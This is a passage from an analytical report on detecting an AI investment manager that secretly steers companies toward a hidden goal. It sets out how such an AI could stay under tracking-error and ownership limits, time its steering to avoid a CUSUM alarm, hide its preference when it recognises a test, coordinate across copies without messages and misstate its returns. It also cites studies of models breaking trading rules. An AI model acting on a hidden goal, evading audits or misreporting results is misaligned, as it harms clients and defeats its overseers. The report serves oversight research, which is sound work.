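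Organisations with a mission, such as development agencies and foundations, gave up between 3.4 and 6.2 points. Investors under political or regulatory pressure gave up between 2.3 and 3.3. Investors whom the law discouraged from pursuing non-financial aims gave up less than others. All of them knew about the social aim, because Barber and colleagues included only funds that stated it. If an AI secretly used its clients' investments to influence companies, the clients would bear a similar cost without having agreed to it.

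They might also take years to notice, because private companies have no daily share price. A pension scheme with 5 per cent of its assets in such a fund would lose only about 0.24 per cent of its total assets a year from a shortfall of 4.7 percentage points.

Ordinary share funds with social aims do not seem to bear this cost. Barber and colleagues note that their returns have not differed statistically from those of other mutual funds. Investors in listed companies mostly trade existing shares at market prices, so they rarely pay for a project that nobody else would finance.

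### Where a shortfall would appear

| Method | Effect on the company | Cost in human-run funds | Visible against a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting existing shares | Can change the board | Not known | No, if the fund holds benchmark weights |
| Buying extra shares | More votes and goodwill from management | About 0.3 to 0.8 per cent a year in bank-owned funds | Yes |
| Refusing to hold shares | Very small | Close to zero in theory | Mainly as tracking error |
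| Soft private finance | A project goes ahead that otherwise would not | About 2.5 to 4.7 points a year | Yes, but often late |

An AI trying to keep its capital would vote and talk to management when that is enough, and buy extra shares or offer finance on below-market terms only when it is not. Comparing returns with a benchmark will therefore mostly catch an AI that requires large stakes, is trying to finance a particular project, or is careless about costs.

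Nobody has measured how much money a fund would lose if an AI used its votes to steer companies, and even for human investors it is unclear whether influence lowers returns. Barber and colleagues cite a study by Dimson and others in which investors' talks with companies about environmental, social and governance issues were associated with unusually high returns. This doesn't settle the question, because investors may approach companies that are about to improve anyway.

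A better test would compare companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where a similar one narrowly failed. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, because only a few votes separated them. Share prices before a vote already reflect what investors expect. If investors think a proposal that would cut a company's value by 1 per cent has an even chance of passing, the shares should fall about 0.5 per cent when it passes and rise about 0.5 per cent when it fails. The difference between the two groups is the proposal's full effect of 1 per cent.

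The test would need many votes. If a company's shares typically move 2 per cent in a day for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 63 narrow wins and 63 narrow defeats to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 1 per cent effect. For a 0.1 per cent effect, they would need more than 6,000 of each. Companies would also have to act on the votes, and the Texas court notes that most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory. Contests for board seats would be more informative but are much rarer.

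The average over all close votes would still not give the cost of an AI's votes, because the AI would choose which companies and issues to steer. Researchers would need the AI's full voting record to pick out the ballots it decided. They could then multiply each company's loss in value by the fund's stake to get clients' loss in dollars, including the part that also lowers the benchmark's return. Private conversations would be harder to test, because they have no close results to compare and often no public date.

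## How long it takes to detect a sacrifice of returns

Ferreira and colleagues had thousands of funds to compare, so they could detect that bank-owned funds lagged by 92 basis points a year. A pension scheme usually has one fund and a few years of results, and luck can easily outweigh a loss of that size over such a short period. How long the scheme would need to detect the loss depends on how much steering reduces returns and how much the fund's active returns vary.

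### The waiting time

Suppose an AI with no particular skill gives up s per cent a year to steering, in a fund with a tracking error of τ per cent. Over T years good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the average active return has a standard deviation of only τ/√T. Dividing the shortfall by this noise gives

z = s√T / τ

Analysts usually want z to reach about 2 before they rule out bad luck, because luck alone would produce such a poor average only about once in 44 cases. Solving for T gives the waiting time:

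years needed = (z × τ / s)²

The table uses z = 2.

| Yearly shortfall | Tracking error 0.1% (index fund) | 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 year | 100 years | 400 years | 1,600 years |
| 0.5% | 2 months | 16 years | 64 years | 256 years |
| 1% | 2 weeks | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |
| 2% | 4 days | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years |

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the steering cost, so halving the cost quadruples the wait. At its maximum tracking error of 2 per cent, Pictet's AI fund could lose 0.5 per cent a year to steering for 64 years before its average result reached the threshold.

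Index funds are much easier to check, because their returns stay very close to the benchmark and a loss of 0.5 per cent a year can be detected within about two months. But if the AI keeps the benchmark's weights and uses the fund's shareholder votes to steer companies, it sacrifices no return (s is zero), and its returns won't reveal the hidden goal however long the record.

Checking returns more often doesn't shorten the time needed to detect a shortfall. The expected shortfall over a month is a twelfth of the yearly one, but the scatter is more than a quarter of the yearly scatter, so twelve monthly figures give no better estimate of the average shortfall than one yearly figure does. More frequent figures do give a better estimate of tracking error, which a client needs before judging an index fund on two months of results.

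The table is also somewhat optimistic. After the number of years shown, z will equal 2 on average, so the client still has an even chance of seeing a smaller value and doing nothing. Suppose the client wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a steering AI and accepts a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an honest one. An honest fund's z exceeds 1.645 in 5 per cent of cases. A steering fund's z exceeds 1.645 in 80 per cent of cases if it averages 0.842 more than that. The wait becomes

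years needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (τ / s)² = 6.18 × (τ / s)²

At a tracking error of 4 per cent, it would take about 396 years to detect a shortfall of 0.5 per cent and about 25 years to detect one of 2 per cent.

### When the AI still beats its benchmark

The calculation so far assumes that an honest version of the AI would match the benchmark. A skilled AI that could beat the benchmark by 2 points a year, but gives up 0.5 points to steer investments toward a hidden goal, still beats it by 1.5. Nobody knows that it could have beaten the benchmark by 2, so the client might never see a shortfall.

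A client might try to estimate what the AI could earn from an earlier period in which it did not steer. This takes even longer, because the average returns of both periods are uncertain and their difference has twice the variance of either one. Each period must last twice as long as the table shows. At a tracking error of 4 per cent, detecting a cost of 2 per cent takes 32 years without steering followed by 32 years with it, and detecting a cost of 0.5 per cent takes 512 years of each.

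Alternatively, the client can decide how much skill it is paying for and test whether the manager has it, as White does in *Judging Fund Manager Performance* for the British consultancy Redington. White sets a modest standard, an average active return of one-fifth of the tracking error. A manager with a tracking error of 5 per cent should then beat the benchmark by 1 point a year, so one that trails it by 1 point is 2 points below standard. By the formula, detecting that shortfall at z = 2 takes 25 years, and White estimates that a client may need 20 to 25 years of such results to draw strong conclusions. An AI that could beat the benchmark by 3 points a year but gives up 1 would still beat it by 2, and so would pass White's test indefinitely.

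White adds that after so long the fund will have different people and systems, which makes the early results less relevant. An AI-run fund could have this problem within a few years, because a new model may not share the old one's goals. If the firm replaces its model every two years, no model has a record longer than that. At a tracking error of 4 per cent, a shortfall must average 5.7 per cent a year to reach z = 2 in two years.

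### Picking out one manager among many

Murphy (1980), in *Why No One Can Tell Who's Winning*, simulated ten years of results for 100 portfolio managers. Murphy programmed ten to outperform over the long term, ten to underperform, and the other 80 to perform at random. As a group, the outperformers earned more than twice what the underperformers did, yet standard tests could hardly separate the managers into their correct groups. Six of the ten best records in the first five years belonged to random managers. Over the full ten years, three managers had significantly positive alphas, and two of those managers were random.

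The tests recognised at most one of the ten good managers. Chance alone would produce about two significantly positive results among 80 random managers at the usual threshold, which is what Murphy found. A steering AI resembles one of Murphy's underperformers, and the tests are equally weak at detecting underperformance. The simulation applies well to AI because noise in share prices makes detection difficult no matter who picks the shares.

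Later researchers have better methods but face the same noise. One method, published in 2010, estimates how many funds have skill after allowing for luck. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou tested it on simulated funds in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* and found that it classified 65 per cent of those with alphas of plus or minus 2 per cent as having zero alpha. An AI that gave up 2 per cent a year, more than twice the shortfall of the bank-owned funds, would probably be classified the same way.

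Detection is harder still when a regulator has to search many funds for the few that steer. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 funds have an AI with a hidden goal. Suppose that steering loses each of the ten 0.5 per cent a year, that honest funds match their benchmarks on average, and that every fund has a tracking error of 4 per cent and a ten-year record. A test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest funds would flag about 50 of them and only about one of the ten that steer. If the regulator raised the threshold until it expected to flag just one honest fund, its chance of catching any given steering AI would fall to about 1 in 300.

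Harvey and Liu's *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) studies this trade-off and concludes that current methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform. It proposes choosing the threshold by how many misses one will accept for each false discovery. For steering, the right balance depends on what the client does after flagging an AI. A client that only examines the AI's votes and trades more closely may be able to tolerate 50 false leads for one real case, but a client that dismisses every AI it flags will mostly dismiss honest ones.

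An auditor could also clear or accuse the same group of AIs depending on which test it used. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) compared two well-known methods that had led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether mutual funds outperform. In simulations, one method often failed to find skill even when some funds had large alphas, and the other too often found skill when no fund had any.

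### Watching for a change month by month

A client does not have to fix a waiting period in advance. In 2003 Philips, Yashchin and Stein proposed monitoring managers with CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control. The client keeps a running score that rises after poor months and falls after good ones, and investigates when the score crosses a threshold. The update each month is

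new score = max(0, old score − IR + (good IR + bad IR) / 2)

Here IR is the month's annualized active return divided by the tracking error. "Good IR" is the information ratio the client expects of a capable manager, and "bad IR" is the level the client wants to detect. If good IR is 0.5 and bad IR is 0, the last term is 0.25.

Suppose a fund with a tracking error of 4 per cent trails its benchmark by 0.5 per cent in one month. That is −6 per cent a year, so its information ratio (IR) is −1.5 and the score rises from 0 to 1.75. If the fund beats the benchmark by 0.3 per cent the next month, the IR is 0.9 and the score falls to 1.10. If it beats the benchmark by 1 per cent in the third month, the score would fall below zero, so it is reset to zero.

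Uthaisaad's *cusumActMgr*, the documentation for software that runs this test, reports that the test typically takes 41 months to detect a fall in the information ratio from 0.5 to 0, with a threshold that produces a false alarm every 84 months on average. An ordinary test would need 16 years to reach z = 2, as the waiting-time formula also predicts.

Much of this gain comes from accepting more false alarms. A pension scheme with 20 honest, capable managers would receive nearly three a year. A standard approximation, which treats active returns as a continuous random walk, shows the trade-off:

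average years between false alarms = (2/δ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

average years to detection = (2/δ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

Here δ is the fall in the information ratio and h is the alarm threshold, on a suitable scale. For δ = 0.5 and seven years between false alarms, the approximation gives a detection time of 41 months, the same as in the documentation. If the client wants only one false alarm every 84 years, detection takes almost 14 years.

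The approximation also shows how the test performs when losses are smaller. The next table assumes a tracking error of 4 per cent and keeps the false-alarm interval at 84 months.

| Steering cost per year | Fall in information ratio | Average months until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 41 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 56 |
| 0.5% | 0.125 | 68 |
| None | 0 | 84 |

An AI that gives up 0.5 per cent a year sets off an alarm only 16 months sooner, on average, than an honest one, so an alarm is almost no evidence of steering. An AI that knew the rule could be even harder to detect if it steered after good months, when the score is at zero, and held back as the score approached the threshold.

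Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tests the firm's own version of such an alarm on share funds between 1993 and 2020. It looks at managers with above-average recent records who then set off an alarm, and counts the alarm as correct if the manager's results did not improve over the next three years. The alarms alone were right 52.8 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Adding a comparison with managers of a similar style raised the figure to 59.5 per cent. No independent party has tested the approach.

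Comparing a manager with similar managers could mislead a client if several of them use the same AI. Morgan Stanley Investment Management treats a slump across a whole group of similar funds as a reason for patience, provided that the group has a good long-term record and the manager has done better than its closest peers. This makes sense when an investment style has gone out of fashion. But if copies of one AI began sacrificing returns for a hidden goal at the same time, their shared shortfall would look like such a slump, and a client following these rules would keep the better-performing half of the managers.

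### Pooling funds run by the same AI

When many funds use copies of one AI, an auditor can also combine their records. If N funds each lose the same amount to steering and their active returns are independent, their average has the same shortfall but only 1/√N of the tracking error, so detecting the shortfall takes 1/N as long.

Copies of one AI are likely to make similar investments, so their results will be correlated. If every pair of funds has a correlation of ρ, then

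years needed for N funds = years needed for one fund × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For a shortfall of 0.5 per cent and a tracking error of 4 per cent, the formula gives these waiting times in years:

| Number of funds | Independent results | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 26 | 49 | 141 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 28 | 129 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 takes away most of the benefit of having 100 funds. Adding more funds can't bring the wait below ρ times the wait for one, which is about 26 years in this case. Pooling therefore works best across funds that have little in common, such as one that buys Japanese banks and another that buys small American manufacturers.

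A single client rarely has enough funds using the same model to detect a shortfall by averaging their returns. The AI's developer, a regulator or a large investment consultancy might, if they know which funds use which model. They would also need a reason to think that the copies share a goal and sacrifice returns for it in the same way. If one copy steers power companies and the rest are honest, averaging would make its shortfall too small to detect.

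### Looking at holdings and trades

Returns depend on both the AI's decisions and unrelated movements in share prices. Holdings and trades record the decisions directly, so they can reveal a preference much sooner. In the five-company example, a list of holdings would immediately show that the AI had put an extra 5 per cent of the fund into the power company.

Published lists of holdings leave out what happens between reporting dates. *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds* (Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng, 2008) measures this with the return gap, the difference between a fund's reported return and the return on the portfolio it last disclosed. If the disclosed portfolio would have earned 6.5 per cent and the fund reports 6.2 per cent after a fee of 0.1 per cent, trading since the last disclosure cost investors 0.2 per cent. Kacperczyk and colleagues found that these hidden actions persistently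 added value in some funds and destroyed it in others, and that the gap helped predict later performance.

The return gap could expose an AI that buys a company's shares to support their price and sells them before the next report. It would not expose an AI that openly holds too many power shares, because the disclosed portfolio contains the same shares and makes the same loss. The gap is most useful alongside an examination of the holdings.

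#### An audit based on returns and weights

Aldridge (2026), in *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*, proposes auditing an investment algorithm from the outside, using only each period's returns and portfolio weights. The aim is to estimate the algorithm's regret, the gap between its results and what the best portfolio could have been expected to achieve. If cₜ stands for the costs of the possible investments in period t (for shares, their returns with the sign reversed) and πₜ for the weights the algorithm chose, then

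regret = Σ Cov(cₜ, πₜ) + Σ c̄ₜ · bₜ

The covariance measures whether the algorithm tends to hold more of an investment when its costs are high. In the second sum, c̄ₜ is the average cost and bₜ is the algorithm's bias, its average weights minus the best weights. The second sum is zero if the algorithm chooses the best weights on average. If costs are also independent and identically distributed across periods, an auditor can measure regret from the covariances alone.

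A steering AI would break the condition about average weights. Suppose it always puts an extra 5 per cent of the fund into the power company instead of the retailer, whose expected return is 4 points higher. The fund loses 0.2 per cent a year. A constant holding has no covariance with returns, so the whole loss appears in the second sum. To calculate that sum, the auditor must know the best weights, which again means knowing what the AI could have earned if it were honest. Aldridge's correction substitutes a reference portfolio for the best weights, so the result depends on which portfolio the auditor picks.

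Noise in returns slows this method too. As in the waiting-time formula, the number of periods it needs grows with the variance of the results and with the inverse square of the error the auditor will accept. Aldridge also lets the algorithm see each period's costs before it decides, which no share picker can do. The tests used American share prices from 2016 to 2025 and simple rules, such as buying after a rise, so they do not show whether the audit would find a hidden goal.

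Even a lasting tilt does not prove that an AI has a hidden goal. Aldridge cites research by Carlin and colleagues in which leading language models kept recommending shares that had recently risen and were very sensitive to the market, even after the researchers had told them to keep that sensitivity close to the market's own. An auditor who finds that an AI favours power companies therefore has to consider whether the tilt is merely a habit.

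#### Comparing an AI with a prediction of itself

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether human fund managers would buy more of each holding, sell some or leave it almost unchanged in the next quarter. Their data covered 1,706 actively managed American share funds between 1990 and 2023. For each fund, they trained the network on 20 quarters of data about the manager's trades, the companies, other funds and the economy, then tested it on the next eight quarters. It predicted 71 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the manager's most common action. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

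Cohen and colleagues' result suggests a way to test an AI manager for hidden goals, although they studied neither AI managers nor hidden goals. An auditor could predict what the AI would buy if it cared only about returns, then check whether its departures from the prediction favour particular companies. An honest AI should buy more shares in power companies than predicted about as often as it buys fewer.

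A rough calculation suggests how quickly this might work. A fund with 100 holdings makes 400 quarterly decisions a year, and a network as accurate as that of Cohen and colleagues would get 116 of them wrong. If a tenth of the holdings are power companies, about 12 of the errors concern them. Suppose the hidden goal shifts the split from 50:50 to 60:40. The auditor then needs

(2 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 100 errors

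to reach z = 2, because a single even split has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the shift is 0.1. That takes between eight and nine years for one fund, or less than a year for ten funds whose errors are independent. Returns alone could take centuries. The 60:40 split is only an assumption, and a subtler preference would take longer to find.

The predicted portfolio can also serve as a benchmark. If the AI's real portfolio has a tracking error of only 0.5 per cent against it, the waiting-time formula implies that a steering cost of 0.5 per cent would take four years to detect, even if the AI is skilled enough to beat the market.

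It is hard to predict how the AI would act without its hidden goal. A network trained on the AI's own record could detect only a change in behaviour, because if the AI had favoured the power shares from the start, the network would predict that it would continue to. An auditor might train the network on other AIs' records instead, but those AIs could share the goal if they came from the same developer.

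Surprising trades are suspicious only if they consistently favour the same companies for no evident investment reason. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the least predictable managers outperformed the most predictable by 0.79 per cent over the following year. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were also harder to predict. An auditor who treated every surprise as a warning would therefore tend to suspect the best managers.

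An auditor can also test an AI in a way that is impossible with a human, by presenting the same decision hundreds of times and changing only one detail, such as whether the power company gives data centres priority. If the AI buys more of the company's shares when data centres get priority, although the forecast profits are identical, the auditor can detect the preference in an afternoon. This requires access to the model, which a pension scheme would have to negotiate with the firm that runs it. A capable AI might also recognise the exercise as a test and hide its preference.

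### Wrong benchmarks and false returns

All the waiting times assume that the client uses a suitable benchmark and sees true returns. Managers often choose the benchmark themselves. *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified American stock funds named an index in their prospectus that did not match the kind of companies they held. For example, a fund that held small companies might compare itself with an index of large ones. Investors still paid attention to how these funds performed against the named index.

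An AI that could choose its benchmark could hide its steering cost in the same way. If small companies beat large ones by 1 percentage point a year, a fund of small companies that loses 0.5 points to steering beats an index of large companies by 0.5 points. Clients can prevent this by choosing the benchmark themselves, or by adjusting returns for the fund's style, as alpha does. A closer match to the fund's style would usually also reduce tracking error, so any shortfall would show up sooner.

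False returns are a more serious problem, because no statistical test can correct for them. For years, Bernard Madoff reported steady profits to his clients from trades that never took place. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, client statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. Madoff could invent the figures because his own firm produced the clients' statements and was also the custodian, responsible for holding their assets. The US securities regulator had received several warnings but did not check the trades with an independent source.

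An AI that writes its own reports might misstate its results too. In simulations designed to provoke misconduct, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, found that most of the ten language models they tested chose harmful or deceptive actions in more than 65 per cent of cases, including some set in finance. As with Madoff, the protection is to have a separate bank hold the shares and someone outside the AI's control calculate the fund's value from the bank's records and market prices. This works well for listed shares but much less well for private companies, because the bank can confirm that the fund owns a stake without being able to look up its value.

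### An experiment that would time the discovery

Researchers could plant a known preference in an investment AI and time how long auditors take to find it. They might prepare 200 test portfolios, half run by an honest AI and half by versions trained to favour power companies. The preference would cost each affected portfolio 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent a year. The auditors would not know which AI ran each portfolio.

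One team of auditors would see only returns, another would also see holdings and trades, and a third could question the AI and rerun its decisions. For each team, the researchers would record how long detection took and how many honest AIs the team accused. With about 100 steering portfolios, they could estimate the fraction each team caught to within roughly 10 percentage points. Simulated markets would let them generate centuries of returns quickly. They could not simply replay past markets, because a language model may remember which stocks did well.

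The AIs should also vote shares and talk to simulated company managers, so that some could steer companies without giving up any return. The team that saw only returns should fail completely to detect these AIs, and the experiment would show whether the other teams did better. A planted preference may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, so the experiment would probably underestimate how long it takes to detect an accidental one. The measured times would still be the first direct evidence of how much sooner an auditor finds a hidden goal with trades or model access than with returns alone.

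## Whether mandate limits prevent steering

Finding a hidden preference in returns or trades takes time, whereas a limit on what a fund may hold works from the first day. If the pension scheme's mandate caps any one holding at 5 per cent of the fund, the AI cannot put 15 per cent into the power company, whatever its reasons. But most such limits exist to control the client's risk, so they measure a holding as a share of the fund rather than as a share of the company, which is what matters to an AI that wants influence.

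### What a tracking-error limit permits

A share's company-specific volatility is the yearly standard deviation of the part of its return that the wider market does not explain. If the AI adds to one holding and trims all the others slightly to pay for it, then approximately

added tracking error = active weight × company-specific volatility

Holding 2 percentage points more of a share than the benchmark does adds 0.5 per cent to tracking error if the share's volatility is 25 per cent. Ten such holdings, if independent, partly offset one another and together add √10 × 0.5, or about 1.6 per cent. The AI could therefore move a fifth of the fund into ten favoured companies and stay within a tracking error limit of 2 per cent, like the one on Pictet's AI fund.

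The share of a company that those 2 points buy depends on the fund's size. The table assumes a company worth $20 billion. Its last column gives the largest extra stake the limit allows if the AI favours only one company. That stake is 8 points, because 8 per cent of the fund times a volatility of 25 per cent equals the 2 per cent limit.

| Fund size | Value of 2 points | Share of company bought with 2 points (%) | Share of company bought with 8 points (%) |
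|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $10 billion | $200 million | 1 | 4 |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 10 | 40 |

Clients bear the same risk in all three funds, so they have no obvious reason to tighten the limit as a fund grows, even though the AI's possible influence grows a hundredfold. A very large fund can buy a large stake even under a strict limit. An index fund of $1 trillion with a tracking error limit of 0.1 per cent could put an extra 0.4 percentage points of its assets, or $4 billion, into the company, which is a fifth of the company's value.

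The tracking error limit constrains an AI more when it wants to steer a whole industry, because shares in one industry tend to move together. If the power companies' returns have a correlation of 0.3 after removing the effect of the market, ten extra holdings of 2 points each add 3.0 per cent of tracking error, compared with 1.6 per cent if the returns were uncorrelated, and only six fit within the limit. The limit does not constrain an AI that keeps the benchmark's weights and steers with votes, since its votes leave active return unchanged.

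### Limits on owning too much of a company

Some rules directly limit ownership of a company. Under the UCITS Directive, which covers most funds sold to the public in the European Union, a management company may not acquire voting shares that would enable it to "exercise significant influence over the management of an issuing body". The rule appears in *Article 56*, published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. It counts all the UCITS funds that one company manages, so a manager cannot avoid it by splitting a stake among them.

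The article caps a fund's holding of a company's non-voting shares at 10 per cent but sets no percentage for voting shares, so national law has to decide where significant influence begins. A 4 per cent stake would probably be allowed, even though it can decide a close vote. The rule also doesn't count shares held by a manager's hedge funds or by other managers. If five fund houses license the same AI and each holds 4 per cent of the power company, the AI can direct 20 per cent of the votes, but the article applies to each house's stake separately.

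Under the US Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund that calls itself diversified must, for three-quarters of its assets, keep each company to at most 5 per cent of the fund and hold at most 10 per cent of the company's voting shares. For the $100 billion fund, 10 per cent of a $20 billion company is $2 billion, which matches the 2 points in the example. The remaining quarter of the fund is exempt from both caps. The AI could use it to buy $8 billion of the company without breaching either the diversification test or the tracking-error limit, though the company's takeover defences would probably stop it well before it bought that much. The test applies to each fund separately, so several funds under one manager can together own far more than 10 per cent of a company.

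American law also relies on disclosure. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake publicly. An investor that may seek to influence control of the company must set out its plans in a long form, Schedule 13D, while a passive manager can file the shorter Schedule 13G. In February 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance that narrowed access to the short form. A manager may lose access by pressing a company for a specific change, for example by making its support for directors depend on the company's agreement. It may still explain its views and how they inform its votes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

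An investor's purpose determines which form it files, so a firm that does not know about its AI's hidden goal could sign the short form in good faith. Investors who agree to act together count as one for the 5 per cent threshold, but copies of an AI at different firms might vote alike because they had the same training, and a regulator would probably find no agreement between them.

Norway's government pension fund, which holds about $2 trillion, combines the two kinds of limit. Under its 2025 mandate, the fund could own at most 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares, and its expected tracking error could not exceed 1.25 percentage points. The ownership cap restricts the fund's influence over companies much more than the tracking error limit does. The fund holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so raising its stake in a $20 billion company from 1.5 to 10 per cent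 would take $1.7 billion, less than a thousandth of its assets. With the volatility used above, this would add about 0.02 percentage points to tracking error. Fifty independent increases of that size would add only 0.15 percentage points and make the fund a leading shareholder in fifty companies.

Even with a 10 per cent cap, a large shareholder can be persuasive in private. But the Norwegian fund publishes its voting intentions five days before each meeting, so other shareholders have time to question a strange vote and outvote it.

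### Texas v. BlackRock

The most prominent legal dispute over managers influencing companies began in November 2024, when a group of states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), the states allege that the three used their combined shareholdings in American coal companies to influence output and strategy, reducing coal production and raising energy prices. The Nebraska Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026), goes further, describing a cartel led by BlackRock that made "massive profits" for its members. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the suit.

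The courts have so far ruled only on which of these allegations the states may pursue. In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that the managers had collectively used their shares to try to lessen competition substantially, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). He dismissed part of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling did not establish whether anyone had cut coal output.

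In February 2026, Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle with thirteen states, and denied any wrongdoing. The payment is about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the assets in the Vanguard funds whose investors could already choose how to have their shares voted. Those funds hold more than $3 trillion, according to a company figure reported by ESG Dive. State Street told ESG Dive that there had been no collusion over coal prices.

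BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the suit, arguing in May that the chain from their investments to household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). By 2 November they had narrowed the suit, but the judge let stand claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought on behalf of residents who buy electricity (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

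Whether the managers had any effect on coal output is also in dispute. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), an opinion piece from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the fall in production to cheaper renewable energy. The piece sympathises with the managers' climate work, but the states will still have to deal with this objection. A useful test would compare mines whose owners had all three managers as large shareholders with similar privately owned mines, which had no such shareholders.

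If the allegations were true, the people harmed were electricity customers, who cannot use the checks available to a client. In the pension scheme example, households given lower priority than data centres would likewise have no money in the fund to withdraw, and would depend on a state or a regulator to act for them.

The states could also cite public acts, since the managers had joined investor groups with climate aims. Vanguard's settlement gives the states more evidence, including documents from up to eight people's files and Vanguard's records of voting and meetings with American coal companies. Investigators of an AI would instead want its prompts, logs and drafts. Those could be more complete than any human's emails, but several copies of an AI with the same goal could pursue it without exchanging messages.

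#### What Vanguard promised

The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) is the most detailed attempt in this dispute to define what a passive shareholder may not do. For five years, Vanguard must vote and talk to companies solely to further its investors' financial interests, defined as the best long-term returns for each fund. It may not try to direct a company's strategy or operations, nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals, canvass other shareholders for votes or threaten to sell its shares to pressure a company. At the start of every meeting, it must tell the company that it does not intend to influence strategy and that its support for a director does not depend on the company acting on what they discuss. This closely follows the SEC staff's guidance.

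These rules would bar an AI from asking the power company to serve data centres first. The company's executives would have heard the opening statement, so they would know that such a request was improper. But Vanguard may still vote and discuss corporate governance with companies. The AI could oppose directors who resist its aim and cite poor oversight as its reason. Anyone who objected would have to show that this was not the real reason, which is also the difficulty with the injunction in the American Airlines case.

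The commitments cover American shares held by the U.S. funds that Vanguard runs itself, but not its foreign funds or those run by outside managers. Vanguard's stewardship team is not allowed to discuss votes on American shares with the outside managers. This is a sensible barrier between people, but it would do little if both sides used the same AI model, because two copies could reach the same vote without communicating.

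Vanguard also promised to try to offer investors a choice of voting policy by the end of June 2027, in funds that together hold at least half of its American share assets. One option must be to vote as each company's management recommends. If the owners of a fifth of a fund chose their own policy, an AI voting the fund's shares would lose a fifth of its votes. The choice works less well against an AI that supports management, because investors who pick the management option would vote the same way as the AI.

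The Texas attorney general called Vanguard's deal historic, while the law firm Ropes & Gray considered it a statement of existing industry practice, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. If Ropes & Gray is right, most large managers already work within similar rules, and a steering AI would already have adapted to them.

### Whether an AI keeps to its limits

A mandate limit can be an instruction that the AI reads or a rule that a separate program applies to every order. Even an AI with no hidden goal may break a limit that is only an instruction, because language models do not follow instructions reliably.

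*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily share recommendations from several models. With no limit on sensitivity to the market, the models picked shares that moved on average 1.6 per cent for each 1 per cent move in the market. In January 2026 the researchers added a request to keep this sensitivity between 0.9 and 1.1, and the models persistently chose portfolios near the top of the range, according to a summary in the research library Altiorem, *AI managed household portfolios*. The models seem to have respected the limit while taking nearly as much market risk as it allowed. With no limit on concentration, one version of ChatGPT put 18 to 20 per cent of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. Carlin and colleagues caution that they imitated untrained household investors and that a professional might write more precise requests, according to ThinkAdvisor's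 *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026).

A test with explicit trading rules found outright breaches. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) let five leading models trade shares and cryptocurrencies with imaginary money at live prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026. They gave the models hard rules and softer preferences, told them which took priority, and used a program to check each decision. GPT-5.4 passed the hard-rule checks only 68 per cent of the time. Its return was 5.74 per cent, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's 5.77 per cent, but on a score that combines the rules and preferences, DeepSeek reached 0.85 and GPT-5.4 only 0.63. A client who looked only at returns could not have told which model followed its instructions better.

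The trial lasted only thirty days, and newer models may do better. But these models had no known reason to break the rules. An AI with a hidden goal would have a reason, and it could pass off a deliberate breach as an ordinary mistake.

#### Limits in code

Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, measured how much difference automatic enforcement makes. They asked three fairly small models to divide money among 16 ETFs under caps on volatility, fees and concentration. The prompts also nudged the models towards a particular bias, such as enthusiasm for energy shares. On the test cases, 67.2 per cent of first drafts broke at least one cap. Asking a model to criticise its own draft, or to make five and pick the best, tended to help but did not eliminate breaches. For the most cautious type of investor, every draft failed, partly because the caps left very few permitted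 portfolios.

A program then replaced each faulty draft with the nearest portfolio that met all the caps, and no violations remained. If dᵢ is the draft's share in investment i, the program in essence picks the permitted shares wᵢ that minimise

Σ (wᵢ − dᵢ)²

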